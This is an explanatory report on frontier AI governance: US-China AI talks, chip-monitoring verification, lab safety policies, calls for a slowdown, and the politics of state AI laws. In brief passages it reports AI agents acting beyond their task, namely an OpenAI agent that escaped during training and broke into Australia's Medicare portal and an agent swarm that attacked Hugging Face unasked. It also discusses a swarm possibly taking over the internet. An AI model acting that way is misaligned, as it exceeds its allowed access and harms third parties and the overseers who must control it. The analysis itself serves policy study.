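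Trump's remarks that week contradicted any broader reading of the agreement. Before the talks, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The day after Xi's visit, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and should not cooperate with China on AI while America was ahead (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

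Written and spoken claims differed more in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It presents this as Xi's view rather than an agreement, and does not mention military AI.

The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the television network CNBC that the leaders had reached an agreement on that subject. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first claim would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the decision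 to go to war. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. It concerns how armies use AI, so even if both governments keep to it, a lab could comply without changing how it trains or tests a model.

### Verification

A binding agreement between the two countries would need a way to catch cheating. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes one based on monitoring chips. Companies would tell their own government before starting a very large training run. The biggest data centres would send anonymised reports of their chip use to auditors. An auditor could also send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A late answer might mean that a chip was busy on an undeclared run, and the auditor could check this without seeing the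 data or the model. Inspectors could later visit to compare the reports with the machines. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor the national systems.

Frontier AI suits this approach in some ways. The data centres are enormous, and many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 makers. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less effective if labs learned to train models with far less computing power or across many scattered sites.

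Chip audits also can't show how carefully a lab works, because they only measure how much computing it does. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal escaped during training that the company was free to conduct, so an audit would have found nothing wrong. To prevent such accidents, inspectors would have to examine a lab's tests and internal safeguards, which are among the things it most wants to hide from competitors and foreign governments.

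The reward for cooperating is also weaker than it was in 2024. Belfield proposes letting only countries with certified rules import the best chips. In November 2026, Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own. He thought the Chinese chips were many years behind, so access might still appeal to China. But the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions again three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China could reasonably doubt that cooperating on safety would restore its access.

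### Host states that refuse to be bound

Verification would matter only if both host states wanted an agreement, and the American government does not want one. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Xi has been much more willing to speak of cooperation, but China gives up little by doing so while the United States refuses, and the Chinese account of the meeting contains no offer to let foreigners inspect Chinese labs.

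In September the leaders of Australia, Canada, Finland, Norway, Singapore and the European Commission signed a joint statement that AI must remain under human control. Anthony Albanese also called on the United States and China to agree to something like the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, according to Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* (2026). The comparison is awkward because that treaty mainly stops countries without nuclear weapons from getting them, whereas an AI treaty would have to restrain the two countries in the lead, which have the most to lose from signing.

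### How shared standards can still change practice

Supporters of softer agreements argue that labs will adopt a common procedure if it saves them from meeting each country's requirements separately, and that lawmakers can later make it compulsory. Safety frameworks are the best example. A few labs invented them, the Seoul commitments spread them to others, and California and the EU then wrote them into their rules. Wilhelm also sees the Seoul commitments reflected in a set of safety commitments in China, where American and European law has no direct force.

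Joint testing works similarly. When safety institutes share software and methods, a small country can examine a model without building everything itself, and British testers have already got labs to fix faults without a law requiring it. The argument is weaker for measures that would cost a lab money or slow it down. No lab is known to have held back a model because of the Seoul commitments or the G7 code.

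The US–China incident channel could be useful even without an agreement on rules. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the Washington summit brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. If an American lab's AI agent broke into a Chinese government system, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. The channel would need officials who answer at once and know whom to call. Australia lacked such officials when OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal arrived.

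## Company safety rules and market competition

Governments have found it hard to agree on limits for frontier labs, so labs write many of the rules they follow day to day. A company can write a safety rule in a few weeks and apply it at any of the five points of influence, including training, where most governments have had little effect. It can weaken the rule just as quickly, and competition may give it a reason to do so.

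### How a lab's safety policy works

The leading labs publish policies that link a model's dangerous abilities to the safeguards it must have. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) is a fairly simple example. It sets two thresholds each for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could give someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. The "Critical" threshold covers greater dangers, such as helping an expert create a new kind of threat, and requires safeguards while the model is still in development. An internal safety group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

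Anthropic has a similar policy, which it describes as a voluntary framework. The company published the first version in September 2023. Under the October 2024 version, the board of directors had to approve any change after consulting a trust meant to look after the company's public mission, and no government had a vote. Three revisions, each with the changes marked, took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026.

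Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists substantive revisions, including updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop novel biological or chemical weapons. An updated threshold isn't necessarily weaker, because a lab may discover that its old test measured the wrong thing. But a company that sets its own limit can also move it as its models get close.

Applying a threshold also takes judgement. Anthropic's threshold for automated research concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI improves. On 9 November 2026 the company wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be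 true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading. Still, an outsider would have had little basis for judging whether extra safeguards were due.

Anthropic also sets itself safety goals with deadlines, which makes it easier to hold to account. In February 2026 it promised to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks that matched all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October, almost three months early. The public can check the date, but Anthropic itself judged whether the method matched the participants.

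### A guarded release, a withheld model and a loosened rule

Anthropic's policy clearly changed how it released a model in May 2025. The company could no longer rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic technical knowledge make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so it released the model with classifiers that blocked conversations about such weapons and with stronger protection for the model's weights. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the policy's threshold for these safeguards, so it could have applied the policy less strictly.

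In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model to the public. The model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the company gave it only to a limited set of vetted organisations. CSIS considers this consistent with the promises Anthropic made in Seoul, but adds that no authority could have forced this decision and that another company might have decided differently for commercial reasons.

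OpenAI loosened its policy in the same April 2025 revision, adding a clause that allows it to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the danger for everyone, so its own safeguards would do less to reduce that danger. Before using the clause, the company has to confirm that the risk has changed, publicly announce the adjustment and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

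The reasoning makes sense for a single company, because a strict filter on ChatGPT prevents fewer attacks if terrorists can already get help from an unguarded model. But if every lab adopted the same clause, the least careful lab could lower the standard for all of them. A government that relied on company policies would then lose some protection without any vote or consultation.

### What Moonshot left out of training

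Labs usually add safeguards of this kind to a finished model, but they can also limit what the model learns. To limit misuse, the Chinese lab Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33 percent.

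The new model gained 48 points on its predecessor. Without the removal it would have gained 57.5, so the removal cut the improvement by about a sixth. Most of the hacking ability seems to come from general skill at programming and reasoning, which a lab can't remove without ruining the product. A developer worried about hacking can therefore reduce the danger in training, but the model Moonshot released was still far better at hacking than the one before it.

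The choice matters more for Moonshot than it would for OpenAI because Moonshot publishes its weights. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its refusals, but restoring missing knowledge takes more skill and money because it requires collecting the material and training the model again.

No government is known to have ordered the removal, but public testing may have encouraged it. In July, British and American government testers published an assessment of the earlier Kimi K3, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarise. The testers used a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models, and its safeguards did not block the attempts. Moonshot acted three months later. The timing is consistent with some influence from the testers, but Moonshot could equally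 have been thinking of its customers or of officials in Beijing.

The company kept its position despite its caution. On 3 December, its model Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

### The calls for a slowdown

In September 2026, the heads of several American labs asked for the whole industry to slow down, which no company's policy could achieve on its own. On the morning of 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, and by that evening Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had all backed him (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

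In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained that two developments had persuaded him to support a slowdown. Since about the summer, AI had been improving much faster because it was helping to build its own successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. In 2023, he had thought a slowdown made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now believed that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

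His plan has three steps. First, each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, labs in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI did the same. The second step requires government involvement, partly because an agreement among competitors to slow down could be illegal.

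Other executives disagreed. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said each lab should make its own technology safe and already faced "significant liability" if it didn't. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company sells AI chips, said market forces were enough and no new laws were needed. Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control it (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*).

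President Trump answered within two days. He told reporters at his golf resort in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He said the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed*). He also spoke of a "sick conspiracy" against AI and insisted that the United States keep its lead over China (CNA, 2026, *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount*). Two weeks later he signed the voluntary accord with six companies, which includes outside auditors but does not limit the speed of development.

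The argument about China is the strongest part of Trump's answer, and Amodei accepts some of it. He wrote that American labs can slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese labs. If the lead were eight months, for example, the United States would still be ahead after a six-month delay but not after a year's. The public gives the race less weight. Slightly under half of Americans call competing with China on AI highly important, far fewer than say the same about keeping AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

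David Sacks, the former White House adviser, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the appeal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in releasing models, but the passage Rojas quotes from Amodei's announcement is about training.

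This is a rare public example of a lab delaying training for safety reasons. No law required the delay, and Amodei said no particular incident had prompted it. But six weeks is short, and outsiders don't know how firm the November date had been.

### Money, chips and cheap open-weight models

The labs can hardly ignore the market, because they depend on it for enormous sums. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, the largest on record. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of keeping up with the leaders at least doubles every year and may rise 3.5-fold. At that rate, a lab that needs $1 billion for a leading model today will need between $4 billion and about $12 billion in two years. They add that most frontier labs carry more debt relative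 to income than almost any other industry would accept. Such a company needs new products to keep its investors, so a long delay is risky even if it improves the product.

These costs help explain why the United States and China hold about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI, with most AI chips in American data centres. But a large computing budget doesn't protect a lab from its closest rivals. A Google memo leaked in 2023 argued that no lab had a "moat", or lasting advantage, so each has to keep spending to avoid being overtaken.

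American AI labs also face competition from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that American companies large and small were adopting these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called the trend a security risk that would take years to undo, and they wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. These examples show that large American firms will buy from outside the American labs if the price is low enough, though three companies are too few to establish a market share.

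This limits what a government can achieve by regulating only its own labs. If American safety rules made American models much more expensive, some customers would switch to models that American officials can't inspect during training or recall afterwards. An open-weight model also can't be withdrawn in an evening, as Anthropic's two models were in June 2026, which gives foreign customers who worry about losing access another reason to choose one. Moonshot's removal of hacking material is somewhat reassuring, but customers can only trust that the next lab will be as careful.

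### The race as a payoff table

People often argue that competition makes labs careless even if nobody wants a careless industry. To illustrate, suppose two imaginary labs, Northgate and Southport, each decide whether to spend six extra months on safety or rush a model to market. The table shows each lab's expected profit in billions of dollars, after subtracting the likely cost of accidents, with Northgate's profit listed first.

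| | Southport is careful | Southport rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Northgate is careful | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| Northgate rushes | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

If Southport is careful, Northgate earns 10 by rushing and 8 by being careful. If Southport rushes, Northgate earns 4 by rushing and 2 by being careful. Northgate therefore does better by rushing, whatever Southport does, and the same is true for Southport. Both rush and earn 4 each, although each would have earned 8 if both had been careful. A promise to be careful doesn't help much, since each would gain 2 by breaking it.

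The result changes if customers, investors and recruits value caution enough to add 3 to a careful lab's profit. Northgate then earns more by being careful, whether Southport is careful too (11 instead of 10) or rushes (5 instead of 4). A fine of 3 for rushing would have the same effect, because only the difference in profit between the two choices matters. In this example, any reward or penalty above 2 is enough to make caution the better choice.

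So Huang could be right that the market makes new laws unnecessary, but only if the market rewards caution enough. The table also leaves out people who are neither customers nor shareholders. For example, Hugging Face bore part of the harm when OpenAI's agents attacked it. A lab that counts only its own losses will be less careful than the public would like.

### When caution paid

Amodei believes that the market can reward caution, and calls this a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce, but Amodei is an executive describing his own strategy, and he gives no figures.

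Staff can also pressure their employer directly. In 2018, Google employees pressed the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a US military AI programme. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) presents this as an example of how the people who build AI could restrain it where governments will not. Reis also cites evidence that workers have since resisted military contracts less, so companies may not face similar pressure again.

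Anthropic's shares jumped on 30 November after it announced the delay to its next model, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). If investors thought that a lab must rush to survive, the price should have fallen. But the delay was short, the company had just raised $81 billion, and its current models stayed on sale. The shares may also have risen for other reasons. It would take a longer delay, by a lab with less money, to show that investors reward caution.

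Anthropic's experience with Mythos supports the same conclusion. The company withheld the model in April and still sold its shares at a record scale seven months later, so the decision at least did it no lasting harm. Withholding the model may even have advertised how capable it was, in which case investors were rewarding the model's ability and not the company's restraint.

Customers have given weaker signals that they value safety. According to the House chairs, the American companies adopting Chinese models chose them for price, performance and flexibility, not safety. Buyers can easily compare models' prices, but not how carefully labs trained them. Independent testing could give cautious labs evidence to show their customers.

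Companies in other dangerous industries have a further reason to cooperate. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) examines aviation and nuclear power, where groups of companies have been key to improving safety. An accident at one nuclear plant can turn the public against all of them, so each operator has a stake in its competitors' safety. The Hugging Face attack may have given the labs a similar reason to cooperate, which would help to explain why four rivals agreed within a day. But airlines and nuclear operators also answer to regulators who can ground a plane or close a plant, so the record of these industries doesn't show that voluntary groups would work without regulators.

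### How companies shape the laws

Companies can also change the payoffs by influencing the law. In California, for example, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which much of the industry had opposed, in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. CSIS compared the two bills in its study of frontier AI rules.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
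|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Labs, companies that rent out computing power, and auditors | Labs only |
| Ability to shut a model down completely | Required | Not required |
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | Usually 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |

Lawmakers weakened SB 53 before passing it. In July 2025 they added a requirement that labs hire an outside evaluator, then removed it before the final vote. A lab now only has to disclose whether it used one. The early text of New York's law also required outside audits and would have barred labs from deploying models that were too risky, but neither requirement survived. CSIS attributes the loss of the audit requirement to fierce opposition and thinks industry opposition probably explains the other change as well.

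The laws that passed therefore mostly require what the leading labs were already doing. They are useful because a company can no longer quietly stop doing it. But they change little at the five points of influence when they first take effect, and they add the least where the labs' own practices are weakest, because the labs resist new duties there.

Newsom also said he vetoed SB 1047 because it covered only the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security. That concern hardly explains the scope of SB 53, which also covers only very large models and applies its main duties to companies with high revenue. Lawmakers also dropped a proposed provision for the attorney general to recommend covering smaller developers.

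Industry influence has limits, however. Illinois approved a law in 2026 that does require outside evaluation. CSIS also attributes the similarity among these laws partly to the same researchers, campaigners and companies taking part in each debate, including the one over Europe's Code of Practice. Some of what looks like the effect of lobbying may come from lawmakers learning from the few people who know how a frontier lab works.

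Some companies also ask for stricter laws. In November, Amodei repeated his June call for mandatory testing and a power to block dangerous models, and proposed that the law also require evaluators inside each lab and limit AI that improves itself. Anthropic already does some of this, so the law would burden it less than a competitor. This is the advantage Sacks suspected. But the power to block models would also apply to Anthropic's models, so a company that only wanted to burden its rivals would have little reason to ask for it.

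Reis offers a more general explanation for weak laws. According to one theory of international relations, governments often have more to gain from relying on powerful companies than from restraining them, because the companies add to national power. This theory fits Trump's answer in September well, but it fits his administration's order of June 2026 less well, since that order hurt one of the country's leading labs on national security grounds. A government that sees AI as a source of power may also want to control it.

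### Whether the window is closing

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments should act soon because their ability to restrain AI is likely to shrink. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He examines what could prevent governments from stopping AI later if they decided they had to, but doesn't ask them to stop it now.

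His answer starts from a plan for restraint, in which governments would forbid training above a set amount of computing power, gather large groups of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor, and check that other countries did the same. The plan relies on training being harder to hide than running a model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it afterwards takes only a few. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch far more machines. They couldn't rely on deleting the model either, because nobody can yet prove to a rival country that every copy is gone.

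Barnett then lists 15 ways in which the plan could fail, and judges how easily a government could reverse each one.

| How reversible | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | 5 | More efficient training methods, the release of a dangerous model |
| Difficult | 6 | Chips spreading to places nobody tracks, society coming to depend on AI |
| Reversible | 4 | The political influence of AI companies, states refusing inspections |

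The effect of more efficient training is the easiest to quantify. Estimates suggest that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today, which is California's threshold, would take only a tenth as many in just over two years at the slowest estimated rate, or in about seven months at the fastest. If the threshold stayed fixed, it would miss a growing number of capable models, but lowering it would cover more and more companies.

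Barnett recommends measures that cost fairly little today. Governments would track AI chips, keep chip production in a few countries, pay for research on monitoring, require labs to report their models' abilities, and begin talks between the United States and China.

The argument is weakest on when governments should act. Barnett acknowledges that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model would be the first too dangerous to build. He concludes that governments should act early because a warning may come too late. That is reasonable for measures that impose little burden, but the same reasoning would have supported acting in any earlier year, so governments can't use it to decide how much burden is justified now.

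The plan also requires rival powers to inspect each other's data centres, and Barnett thinks their leaders are unlikely to accept this today. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But if today's leaders would refuse, the opportunity he wants to preserve does not exist yet, at least politically.

Some trends may also have the opposite effect. Barnett expects people to resist restraint as they come to depend on AI, but Americans have used it more each year without becoming less worried about it. Better methods of monitoring chips could make a later agreement easier to enforce. Many governments also want weaker measures than he has in mind. California's requirements and Australia's proposals are closer to a system based on legal liability or labs' safety reports, and he accepts that comprehensive monitoring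 may matter little to such a system. Those rules could still work if chips are widely scattered, as long as the companies with the best models remain large enough to find and sue.
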